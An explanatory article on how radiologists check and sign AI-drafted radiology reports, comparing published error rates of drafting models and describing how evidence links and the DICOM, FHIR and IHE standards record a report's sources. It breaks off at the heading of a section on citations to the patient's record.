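# Radiologist Validation of AI-Drafted Diagnostic Reports, and Why Traceability Does Not Guarantee Clinical Accuracy

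## What is an AI-drafted radiology report, and what does a radiologist do to validate it?

A radiology report is a document in which a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, describes what a scan shows and what it probably means. An AI-drafted report is one that an AI system has written, wholly or in part, and that no clinician has yet approved. To validate the draft, a qualified radiologist examines the images, corrects the text and signs it so that other doctors can act on it. Some AI systems work from the scan itself and others only from the words a radiologist has already spoken, and the errors a radiologist needs to look for depend largely on which was used.

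### From the order to the signed report

Suppose a patient with a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung, returns after six months for a chest CT scan, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images. The referring doctor's order gives the reason for the scan and ideally asks a specific question, such as whether the nodule has grown. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) splits the path of such a scan into nine stages, which run from the choice of examination through billing approval, scheduling and image acquisition to interpretation, reporting and follow-up. Drafting software is used during interpretation and reporting. The radiologist opens the new scan from a worklist and compares it with the one from six months before. The radiologist then usually dictates the report. Reporting is still mostly manual dictation, at a pace that can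 exceed 100 reports in a shift, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review from September 2026.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a layout for the report. The findings describe what is on the images, such as a solid 7 mm nodule in the upper lobe of the right lung and no fluid around the lungs. The comparison sets this against earlier examinations, and in this example the nodule also measured 7 mm on the previous CT. The impression gives a diagnosis where possible, or a list of candidate diagnoses otherwise, and any follow-up the radiologist recommends. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) uses the same nodule as the worked example for a proposed reporting system, and its final sentence describes the nodule as "stable".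 That description holds only if the radiologist picked the right earlier scan, found the same nodule on it and measured both in a comparable way.

Sometimes treatment cannot wait for the full reading, so a preliminary report goes out first. The College expects this version to be incomplete but still wants it labelled and archived, because someone may have treated the patient based on it. If the final reading differs in a way that matters, the treating doctor should be told as soon as possible. The final report is the definitive record. The College asks that it be proofread and accepts an electronic signature.

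An unreviewed AI draft is neither of these, because nobody has yet taken responsibility for it. Even a preliminary report contains a physician's reading and may guide treatment. The draft resembles the text a trainee writes for a senior colleague, except that the senior can ask a trainee what they saw and why they were unsure. At the hospital in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior physicians normally write the first version, and senior physicians review and sign it. In the AI workflow there, the software takes a chest X-ray and a basic patient history and returns a report in about three seconds, which the radiologist then pastes into the reporting system and edits.

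### Three kinds of drafting

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies and warns against treating all of these systems as one intervention, because their risks and degree of human control differ. It sorts content errors into omissions, which are clinically relevant findings that the report misses, and commissions, which are unsupported findings that the software introduces, often called hallucinated findings. Every kind of drafting can produce both types of error, but they arise in different places.

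**Drafting from the image.** A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives the scan and writes findings and often an impression. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Harrison.ai that also accepts earlier studies and clinical history. The model covers plain X-rays and mammograms, so it could not draft the report on our CT scan, and it has no clearance for clinical use. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models of this type handle only chest X-rays, largely because the big public collections of paired images and reports are of chest X-rays.

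An image-based draft can go wrong in every way a human reading can. The model may describe a nodule that is not there, miss one that is, put it in the wrong lung or call it stable after comparing it with the wrong scan. Error rates vary widely between models. Mall and colleagues cite a multi-reader study in which hallucination rates ranged from 5.7% for the company's earlier model to 53.8% for a system called MedRAX. The company has an interest in citing a study in which its own model did best, but the range is too wide to support general claims about the safety of AI drafting.

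When a language model drafts the impression from stated findings, the radiologist has already read the scan and dictated those findings. The model condenses them without access to the images. It can omit an important finding, draw a conclusion the findings do not support, or bury the most important finding in a long list. The impression will also lack anything the radiologist missed, such as a second nodule, even if it summarizes the dictated findings accurately.

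*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of drafting on 200 CT reports from cancer patients. Ten clinicians, blinded to the source, rated impressions from the original radiologist, a model tuned on the hospital's own reports, and a general-purpose language model. The original radiologists scored their own impressions slightly higher for completeness than the tuned model's (2.87 against 2.74 on a three-point scale) and saw no meaningful difference in correctness. The general-purpose model's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists', and both the original and the independent radiologists marked them down heavily for length. Some of the researchers work for Rad AI, which sells impression software. A bigger concern is that the independent radiologists barely agreed with one another about correctness (their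 agreement score was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When raters disagree this much about what is correct, a finding of no difference in correctness is weak evidence that the impressions are equally correct.

**Turning dictation into structured text.** The third kind looks the most clerical. Kazemzadeh and Naderi break it into four steps. Software transcribes the speech, extracts the findings, side of the body, measurements, comparison dates and negations, and then places each item in the matching section of a template. Finally, the radiologist reviews both the prose and the extracted items. Typical errors are small changes to the text, such as dropping the "no" from "no mass", writing "left" instead of "right", or replacing millimetres with centimetres. Dictated reports had such errors long before language models, and *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* puts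 the ordinary error rate of radiology reports at around 3–5%, counting wrong sides, omissions, insertions and misinterpretations.

Software that structures existing reports seems to invent fairly little content. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) had an open language model sort written reports into templates, and five trainee radiologists corrected the output for 920 of them field by field. The trainees found content that the source text did not support in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. In the worst-scoring outputs, the main fault was incomplete transcription. The model was less reliable at choosing templates. In a separate test on 914 reports, it picked a suitable set for 87.7% of those covering one body region but only 54.1% of those covering several.

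Content can also end up in the wrong section. The system in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) flagged 90 of 638 dictated CT reports for possible problems, 80 of them for a mismatch between content and section. Puttkammer and colleagues used the source text as the reference, which any test of structuring must do, so a structured report could get a perfect score even if the original radiologist had missed a nodule.

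In practice, a single report can combine these kinds of draft. Rad AI announced in November 2026 that findings and draft text from partner companies' image-reading software can appear inside its reporting product, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). A report may then contain a sentence from an image model next to one the radiologist dictated, along with an impression that a language model wrote from both.

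### What validation consists of

The radiologist looks at the images, compares them with the draft, corrects the draft and signs it. In our example, the radiologist finds the nodule, checks that it is in the right lung and that 7 mm is a fair measurement, and opens the earlier CT to check that the draft used the correct scan for comparison. The radiologist also searches the rest of the chest for anything the draft leaves out. This search is easy to skip because nothing in the text shows that a finding is missing. Proofreading can catch an impression that contradicts the findings, but it can't reveal a second nodule that the draft never mentions.

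The work of validation depends on the kind of draft. With structured dictation, the radiologist has just read the scan and mainly checks that the text still matches what they said. If the AI drafted the impression, the radiologist checks it against the findings and their own judgment of which findings matter most. If the AI drafted the report from the image, no human has read the scan yet, so validation must include a full reading. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* similarly concludes that fully automated models for chest X-rays occasionally produce inaccuracies or omissions, so radiologists need to review their drafts carefully before clinical use.

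To correct a draft, the radiologist may delete false statements, add a missing finding, soften a claim the images do not settle, or rewrite an impression that is accurate but does not answer the referring doctor's question. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want software to keep the side of the body, negations, units and dates visible and editable, and never to add extracted items to the final report without alerting the radiologist. By signing the report, the radiologist takes responsibility for all of its text, including the sentences that software wrote.

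### Performance testing and its measures

Engineers also use "validation" to mean testing the software itself on many cases with known answers, which is more clearly called "performance testing." Kazemzadeh and Naderi's list of such tests includes accuracy for each type of finding, errors in side and negation, measurement error, and whether radiologists can notice and fix the system's mistakes. These tests produce rates across many patients. Radiologist validation checks a single patient's report, which may be wrong even if the system's average results are good.

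Three rates come up constantly. The counts below are invented for illustration: 1,000 chest scans, of which 100 truly show a nodule.

| | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft reports a nodule | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Draft reports no nodule | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a nodule for which the draft reports one, here 90 / 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without a nodule for which the draft reports none, here 855 / 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of reported nodules that are real, here 90 / 135, or about 67%. The 10 missed nodules are omissions, and the 45 reported nodules that aren't real are hallucinated findings.

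Even with the same software, positive predictive value changes with how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had a nodule, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 true reports and 49 false ones, so only 27% of the reported nodules would be real. The same system could badly mislead a radiologist in a screening programme who had learned to trust its drafts in a cancer clinic. Each rate also applies to only one type of finding, while a chest CT report covers many.

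Three further terms are easy to confuse. Traceability is the ability to follow a statement in the report back to the image, measurement, earlier report or software output it came from. Explainability covers methods that try to show why an AI system produced an output, such as heatmaps over the image, written rationales or confidence scores. Clinical accuracy is how well the report matches the patient's true condition, including whether it leaves out anything important.

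### Why drafting is spreading

The main pressure is that the number of scans is growing faster than the number of people who read them. A study of 2.9 million Medicare examinations found that the time from an outpatient scan to its interpretation in the United States rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The increase over the decade from 2014 was 177%, and AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that 92% of that increase came between 2022 and 2024. The average wait was still short in an earlier study from the same institute, at 0.109 days, or under three hours (HealthDay, *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time*, 2026).

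Britain's delays are much longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reported in May 2026 that nearly one million scan results in England took longer than a month. *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, a summary of the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, reports a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists, which the College expects to reach 40% by 2030.

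AI drafting is appealing because it is meant to help radiologists write reports as well as read images. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort true alerts from false ones, whereas a draft saves them from starting with a blank page. The article also reports Rad AI's claim that its own impression software saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

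Nobody seems to have a good independent count of how many radiology reports begin as AI drafts. Rad AI projects that its reporting products will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, but this figure covers the yearly volume of organisations that have selected the software, not the number of reports drafted by AI. The American Medical Association has no product to sell. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of responding physicians use AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries, but it surveyed all specialties and gives no separate figure for radiology reports.

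## How often are AI drafts wrong, and in what ways?

Published failure rates for unreviewed AI drafts range from about 5% to nearly 60%. Some of that spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what raters counted as a failure.

### Types of error

The examples below use the patient with the stable 7 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. Suppose the chest CT also shows a smaller nodule in the left lung, no fluid around the lungs and no enlarged lymph nodes.

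| Error | Example in the draft |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated finding | "Small left pleural effusion", when there is no fluid around either lung |
| Omission | No mention of the nodule in the left lung |
| Wrong side | "7 mm nodule in the left upper lobe" |
| Lost negation | "Enlarged lymph nodes" instead of "no enlarged lymph nodes" |
| Wrong measurement | "17 mm nodule" |
| Wrong earlier scan | "The nodule has grown since the last scan", because the software opened a scan from three years ago |
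| Impression not supported by the findings | "Suspicious for spreading cancer", below findings that describe only small, stable nodules |

An AI draft can contain several errors alongside a correct and useful finding. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reprints a chest X-ray for which the AI draft correctly reported a broken left collarbone. The draft also reported a left pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and mentioned a CT scan that the model had never received. Of the three radiologists who set the reference reading for this X-ray, two confirmed the fracture and none saw a pneumothorax. The original radiologist's report missed the fracture and described the lungs as clear.

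Researchers don't all count these errors in the same way. If a draft places a right-sided nodule on the left, that can count as one error or as two (an omission on the right and a hallucinated finding on the left). Definitions of "hallucination" vary even more. Some researchers use the word for any false finding, and others only for statements that nobody could derive from the image supplied, such as the mention of a CT scan in the example above.

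### Chest X-ray drafts judged by radiologists

Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital asked seven thoracic radiologists whether AI drafts of chest X-ray reports were fit for clinical use. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, each radiologist judged the reports independently, instead of using the common method of comparing each draft with a reference report. The drafts came from KARA-CXR, a model made by the Korean company Soombit.ai, and the X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public outpatient dataset. The study also compared the drafts with radiologists' own reports in every setting except intensive care, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026).

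The panel passed 88.4% of the AI drafts and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports under the standard criterion, which allowed minor revision. That difference is not meaningful. Under the stricter criterion, which required a report to be acceptable exactly as written, the figures fell to 66.8% and 75.7%. About a third of the AI drafts and a quarter of the radiologists' reports therefore needed at least a small change.

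The drafts also missed fewer abnormalities than the radiologists' reports but raised more false alarms. For abnormalities that called for further attention, the drafts had a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81.0%, while the radiologists' reports had 59.4% and 93.6%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 X-rays showed such an abnormality, the drafts would catch 81 and raise 171 false alarms, and the radiologists' reports would catch 59 and raise 58. A radiologist reviewing the drafts would find some abnormalities they would otherwise have missed, but would have to reject about two of every three drafts that reported one. Most of the radiologists surveyed thought the drafts were not yet reliable enough to replace their own reports.

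A sensitivity of 59.4% seems low given an acceptability of 89.2%. Either abnormal X-rays made up a fairly small part of the set, or the panel accepted some reports that omitted an important abnormality. Acceptability is a judgment about whether a report is good enough, so a high rate can hide omissions.

The collarbone case comes from *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model on 2,145 chest X-rays. Four radiologists rated every report, giving 8,580 ratings for each source. They would have signed 70.5% of the AI drafts as their own without changes, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 29.6% of reports by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The specialised model also detected 95.3% of pneumothoraces and 92.6% of cases of air under the skin, but these are only two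 of the 13 findings tested, highlighted in the abstract.

The systematic review by Huang and colleagues gives the error rates behind those acceptance figures. Raters found a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports, and a false finding in 11.3% and 9.7% respectively. The original abstract does not report these rates, so the figures here come from the review. Two of the printed counts need correcting. The review's text gives 1,527 of 8,580 for the AI's false findings, which would be 17.8%, but its summary table gives 971, which matches the 11.3% rate. The original abstract gives the AI's acceptance count as 6,047 of 8,680, but the 70.5% acceptance rate is correct only if the total is 8,580.

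The 8,580 ratings also overstate the size of the evidence, because each X-ray is counted four times. A gap of 0.7 percentage points in missed findings is too small to mean much. The safer reading is that the drafts and the radiologists' reports each missed a finding in about one in six ratings.

### The same patients, five different models

Drafts from different models can differ far more from one another than the best of them differ from radiologists' reports. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran five models on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients with fever or breathing symptoms. Three thoracic radiologists rated the drafts and the hospital's own reports without knowing the source of each. They graded misses on RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale, and counted as serious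 only those that were both unacceptable and clinically significant.

| Source of report | Serious miss | Acceptable with at most minor revision | Acceptable unchanged | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
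| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

Lingshu's drafts were among the clearest but had by far the most serious misses, so a radiologist who takes clear writing as a sign of a careful reading would trust the wrong drafts here.

There are reasons to discount some of AIRead's striking lead over the radiologists. Two of the five authors work at Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. Radiologists at this hospital write very short reports, with a median of five words, which left little room for secondary findings. The raters were not told who had written each report, but MedGemma's were easy to tell apart from the radiologists' because they typically ran to 275 words. From March 2024, a national doctors' strike also left senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their normal work. Overwork can't fully explain the lead, though,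 because the pattern was similar for reports by residents, who did most of the reading before the strike.

Lim and colleagues counted as hallucinations only information that a single frontal X-ray could not supply, such as a reference to an earlier scan or to a phone call with the treating doctor, so the hallucination column leaves out errors such as an invented pneumothorax. The preprint of the same study, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, compares individual findings with a CT scan from the same day. AIRead, which had a hallucination rate of 0.3%, reported a lung opacity in 65 of the 221 patients (29%) whose CT showed none.

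In the CT comparison, models also missed every case of some less common findings. Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces. None of the five models reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, a scatter of tiny spots through the lungs, although these are hard for anyone to see on a plain X-ray. The study gave the models no earlier images and excluded patients whose original reports made comparisons, so it can't show how often a draft is based on comparison with the wrong earlier scan.

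Soombit.ai also makes KARA-CXR, the model in the Seoul study. Hong and colleagues trained their model on 8.8 million X-rays with reports from 42 hospitals, and AuntMinnie gives the same two figures for KARA-CXR. The three most favourable results so far may therefore all concern one company's models, and they are weak evidence about anyone else's.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, a model that also reports on the tubes and lines visible on an X-ray. Raters found at least one critical error in 4.7% of its drafts and in 3.0% of the original radiologists' reports. They found no errors, even minor ones, in 97.4% of the AI's sentences and 97.7% of the radiologists'. Error rates are lower per sentence than per report because each report contains many sentences. If errors occurred at random and each sentence had a 97.4% chance of being correct,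 only 77% of ten-sentence reports would be free of error.

### Other kinds of examination

AI drafts seem to compare less well with human reports for imaging other than chest X-rays, though the evidence is limited. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a board-certified radiologist and two residents rated reports of lower-spine MRI scans without knowing which were written by AI. The board-certified radiologist gave the impressions a median score of 2 in the AI reports and 4 in the radiologists' reports. The AI reports also scored lower for imaging findings, and both residents also preferred the radiologists' reports.

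Heart specialists rather than radiologists read coronary angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries, but the task is similar. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, readers rated 24% of AI reports unacceptable, compared with 12% of reports by the doctors who performed the procedure. Readers flagged hallucinated findings at similar rates, in 17% of AI reports and 14% of doctors' reports. The gap came from omissions, as unacceptable AI reports had almost always missed a narrowing near the start of a major artery.

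Unreported failures could make any of these rates too low. Huang and colleagues assessed how 68 technical studies handled drafts that the software failed to produce or that were unusable, and found high or serious concern in every study. Dropping such drafts before scoring lowers the measured failure rate without improving the model.

### Why textual similarity overrates a draft

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so developers usually score drafts automatically by comparing them with the report a radiologist originally wrote. The oldest scores measure shared wording. BLEU counts the words and phrases two texts have in common, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

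Suppose the radiologist wrote "moderate pulmonary edema", meaning a moderate amount of fluid in the lungs. A draft that reads "no pulmonary edema" contradicts this finding but gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.67 out of 1, because two of the three words match. A draft that reads "moderate fluid in the lungs" is correct but scores 0.25, because only "moderate" matches.

The problem is worse for whole reports, because much of a typical report consists of stock phrases about normal organs, and a model can score well by reproducing them. The one sentence about a tumour is only a few words in a long text, so omitting it lowers the score only slightly, even if the tumour was the reason for the scan.

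Good reports can also score badly. In the Munich experiment from *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports without AI for X-rays that already had a report. Compared with the originals, their reports scored 0.25 on BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, and 0.22 on ROUGE-L. Radiologists differ in their wording and in which minor findings they mention, so a low score may reflect style. Familiar phrasing may also account for most of a high score.

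### Counting errors finding by finding

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for comparing the claims in two reports about a patient. The method needs a radiologist's report as the reference, so it can grade a model but cannot check a new draft that a radiologist is reviewing.

A language model first splits each report into single findings and labels each one critical, urgent, notable or routine. It then pairs findings that concern the same thing, even if the reports disagree about it. Finally, fixed rules and the language model grade the differences within each pair, including side, severity, measurement and change since an earlier scan. An unpaired finding in the reference counts as missed, unless it is a routine normal statement. An unpaired abnormality in the draft counts as unsupported. The main score is the number of errors above the routine level:

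significant errors = missed or contradicted findings + unsupported or misstated claims

The paper's example is a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. According to the reference report, the patient has moderate edema but no embolism. The draft doesn't mention embolism, states that there is no edema, and adds pneumonia. The missing "no pulmonary embolism" counts as critical because it answers the doctor's question, and the denied edema counts as a contradicted finding. With the unsupported pneumonia, the total is 2 + 1 = 3. The draft also describes wear in the spine as "worsening" instead of "stable", but this error isn't scored because the finding is routine.

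Three radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of its pairings and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors, but they agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings. Radiologists also disagree with each other about significance. In a separate set of CT reports, Corbière and colleagues planted errors that they intended to be clinically significant, then asked radiologists to log every error they found. The radiologists rated only 29% of the logged errors as significant. Any count of significant errors therefore depends a good deal on who judges significance.

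On most tests, a single overall error count from the same language model agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did. But RadMatch's longer procedure lets a reader look up each counted error and dispute it.

### CT drafts against an all-normal template

As a baseline for the error counts, Corbière and colleagues wrote a template report for each dataset that describes everything as normal, and used the same text for every patient. The template contains no false findings of disease but omits nearly all the true ones. A model can beat it only by reporting more true significant findings than false ones.

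The team ran 13 CT models on public datasets, and 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset left significantly more serious errors than the template. Only two combinations did better, both on a chest CT dataset called CT-RATE, where NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CT left 1.67 serious errors per report and nnFoundationViT left 1.91, compared with 2.11 for the template. On abdominal CT, no model beat the template, which left 5.34 errors per report on the largest dataset.

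The models reported at most 38% of the significant findings in the reference reports and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported findings per report. Some of these additions had little to do with the patient. One model, Merlin, reported a previous hysterectomy (surgical removal of the womb) in 86% of the abdominal scans whose reference report described a prostate. Another, CT-CHAT, was almost no help in identifying collapsed lung tissue, because it reported the condition in 57% of patients whose reference report mentioned it and 49% of those whose reference report did not.

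Measures of shared wording ranked the methods in the wrong order. On CT-RATE, the template, which was written without looking at any scans, had the highest ROUGE-L score of any method, at 0.448. NV-Reason-CT scored 0.250, although it left the fewest significant errors.

Chest X-ray models did better, which fits the radiologists' ratings. On MIMIC-CXR, a large set of hospital X-rays, the best model averaged 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. But only 6 of 30 combinations of X-ray model and dataset beat the template.

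The template comparison counts a false finding as heavily as a missed one, which is harsh on the models because missed findings are harder for a reviewing radiologist to notice. If false findings counted half as much as missed ones, 7 of the 41 CT combinations would beat the template. If they counted a quarter as much, 13 would, which is still a minority.

The reference reports may also be wrong. RadMatch treats a finding as false if the original radiologist did not mention it, but some of these findings may be real, like the collarbone fracture that a radiologist missed and an AI draft included. Many of them would have to be real to change the result. On two of the four CT datasets, the most favourable model would tie with the template only if 43% and 69% of its unsupported claims were not errors.

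## What does a traceable report record?

An evidence link is a stored connection between one statement in the report and one source item, such as an image or a measurement. Without links, a radiologist checking the words "stable 7 mm nodule" in a draft has to search two scans for the same nodule. Links can save the radiologist that search, and they let someone else trace the statement to its source later. A link's usefulness depends on who or what made it and whether anyone checked it.

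### One sentence and its sources

Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose a system that starts with the evidence and then writes the sentence. Their paper presents a design and no clinical results, so it can show what a record might contain but not whether keeping one improves reports.

For the patient with the nodule, the software first retrieves the new CT, the earlier CT with its report, and any stored measurements. It proposes that the nodule on the new scan is the same one as before and gives the two findings the same identifier. The radiologist sees the two measurements side by side, each with its source image, and confirms or corrects the size and the match. The radiologist then approves the sentence "Stable 7 mm solid right upper lobe pulmonary nodule compared with the prior CT", and the software exports it with a structured record of its sources. The table lists the main items in that record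 and the data standards, explained below, that can hold them.

| Item | Value in the example | Where the standards can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding identifier | NODULE-01, on both scans | DICOM Structured Reporting; FHIR BodyStructure |
| Current image | Series 3, image 142 | DICOM Structured Reporting; FHIR ImagingSelection |
| Earlier image | Series 2, image 138, from 3 November 2025 | DICOM Structured Reporting; FHIR ImagingSelection |
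| Current measurement | 7 mm, confirmed by a radiologist | DICOM Structured Reporting; FHIR Observation |
| Earlier measurement | 7 mm | DICOM Structured Reporting; FHIR Observation |
| Outline of the nodule | AI-generated, then reviewed | DICOM Segmentation |
| Software version | Template version 1; no AI version given | DICOM Structured Reporting; FHIR Device |
| Review status | Approved; reviewer's role is "radiologist" | FHIR Provenance |
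| Final sentence | As quoted above, in the findings | FHIR DiagnosticReport |

The example omits some details an investigator would want. An AI system outlined the nodule, but the record doesn't identify the system or its version. It gives the reviewer's role but not their name or the time of approval. Kazemzadeh and Naderi call the example simplified, and elsewhere in the paper they ask for a source, a review status, a time and, where relevant, a version for every item. They also want the record to separate items that deserve different degrees of trust, such as a measurement that a radiologist confirmed and a comparison that software extracted from an old report.

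Some sentences in a report, such as "No pleural effusion," do not correspond to any one image or measurement. For these, Kazemzadeh and Naderi accept a template default or the radiologist's own review as the recorded origin. A report can therefore be fully traceable in their sense even if many of its sentences are not linked to any image.

### What each standard stores

DICOM is the standard format for medical images and their accompanying data, and it lets a report cite a specific image as "series 3, image 142". Its Structured Reporting format stores measurements as a tree of coded items instead of prose: a nodule, its site, a diameter, the number 7, the unit. The template for this purpose groups measurements and, according to DICOM's *Addition of Measurement Report Root Template for Planar and Volumetric ROIs*, gives each group a tracking identifier so software can match next year's measurement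 to this year's. DICOM's *Content Mapping Resource* (2026) also has an optional entry for identifying the algorithm behind a measurement. DICOM Segmentation stores the outline as a mask that marks which parts of the image belong to the nodule.

FHIR, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, carries the report into the hospital's general record system as a set of small linked records. DiagnosticReport holds the report, Observation holds a single finding or measurement, and ImagingStudy points to the scan. In an example from HL7's *DICOM® SR to FHIR Resource Mapping IG*, a lesion called "Nodule 1" keeps the same unique identifier when software converts its data from DICOM to FHIR, so the image archive and the patient's record can still refer to the same nodule.

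IHE, which writes detailed rules for using such standards together, has drafted the fullest account of how to code a radiology report. Its *Imaging Diagnostic Report (IDR)* (2026) lets a report link a diameter to the exact line the radiologist drew across the nodule, not just to the image. If two tumours merge, the new entry carries both old tracking identifiers, and if one splits, each part gets a new identifier and the old entry links to both.

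But much of this is optional. IHE requires software to be able to code at least one finding, but it permits reports with no coded findings. In July 2026 IHE still did not recommend the format for production use. The same warning applies to IHE's *Interactive Multimedia Report (IMR)* (2024), which specifies reports with interactive image content. IHE also notes that text messages in an older HL7 format remain a very common way to distribute reports, and these messages carry little coded information. A hospital could therefore create the whole record for the nodule but send the referring doctor only the sentence.

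### Boxes from the model that writes the draft

Kazemzadeh and Naderi's links depend on someone or something measuring the nodule first. A model that drafts straight from the image has no such step, so researchers have trained models to output locations along with the text. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task, called grounded report generation, for chest X-rays. It defines a grounded report as a list of sentences that each describe at most one observation, with one or more boxes marking the observation on the image if it has a definite location. "No pneumothorax", "lungs are clear" and "diffuse opacity" need no box.

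MAIRA-2 generates the box in the same way as the words. Its vocabulary includes extra items that stand for positions on a 100-by-100 grid laid over the X-ray. After it writes a sentence about a finding, it generates four of these items for the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. It learned to do this from about 72,000 training examples of grounded reports. The box is therefore a second prediction by the same model, made during drafting, and does not record which pixels led to the sentence. Nobody checks the sentence or the box until a radiologist opens the draft.

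Bannur and colleagues used a language model to compare MAIRA-2's output with annotated reports. They counted a location as correct if at least half of the boxed area fell inside the matching reference boxes. When a sentence with a box was true according to the reference, the location was usually correct (69% of the time on a private set of US X-rays and 80% on a public set called PadChest-GR). Among all sentences with a box, only 34% and 37% had both the text and the location right. Dividing these rates by the first pair shows that only about 49% and 46% of the boxed sentences were true, so a box was a poor guide to whether a finding was true.

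Later models place boxes more accurately. Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026) trained a model, CURE, on paired phrases and boxes, and repeatedly shifted the training towards the body regions and findings it was getting wrong. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. When given a phrase to locate on PadChest-GR, CURE scored 0.45 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.28. If two boxes are the same size, a score of 0.45 means that about 62% of each lies inside the other. On a dataset that CURE had not seen in training, CURE scored 0.24 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.16. The paper also shows an X-ray on which MAIRA-2 put its box roughly over the left collarbone and reported a fracture that wasn't there.

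A separate model trained to locate phrases can also add the boxes afterwards, and *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) points out that such a model can work on the output of any existing report generator. Each box then shows where the separate model matched the phrase, which may not be the part of the image that the report generator relied on.

*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCarve, a model that reverses the usual order by picking image regions before it writes the text. It picks sets of anatomical regions from a chest X-ray, such as two zones of the same lung, then writes the text for each set separately, using image data from those regions. The order might matter because, in an experiment by other researchers that the paper cites, the more of a report a model had already received, the less difference it made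 whether the image was real or blank. RadCarve avoids that particular problem because it writes each passage without reading the others. The separation isn't complete, because the text generator also receives a summary that the model computes partly from the whole image.

Yang and colleagues tested RadCarve on 31,271 X-rays. They matched its passages to the reference passages by text, then compared the linked regions. RadCarve scored 0.45 for correct links on a scale from 0 to 1, a clear improvement on two earlier models, which scored 0.19 and 0.09. The score combines the share of RadCarve's links that were correct, which was only 42%, with the share of reference links it recovered, which was 49%. A region such as a lung zone is also less informative to a radiologist than an arrow to a nodule.

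*A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) describes a CT model that can outline anatomical regions and write report text for each. Other systems for three-dimensional scans keep a trace only in their training data. In *MRI2Rep*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn old liver MRI reports into coded labels, and stored each lesion label with the sentence that justified it. Two radiologists checked the labels and kept 97–98% of them, compared with 76–82% when the language model did not have to supply the evidence. The new reports MRI2Rep drafts place a lesion in one of nine liver sectors but have no link to an image.

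### Citations to the patient's record

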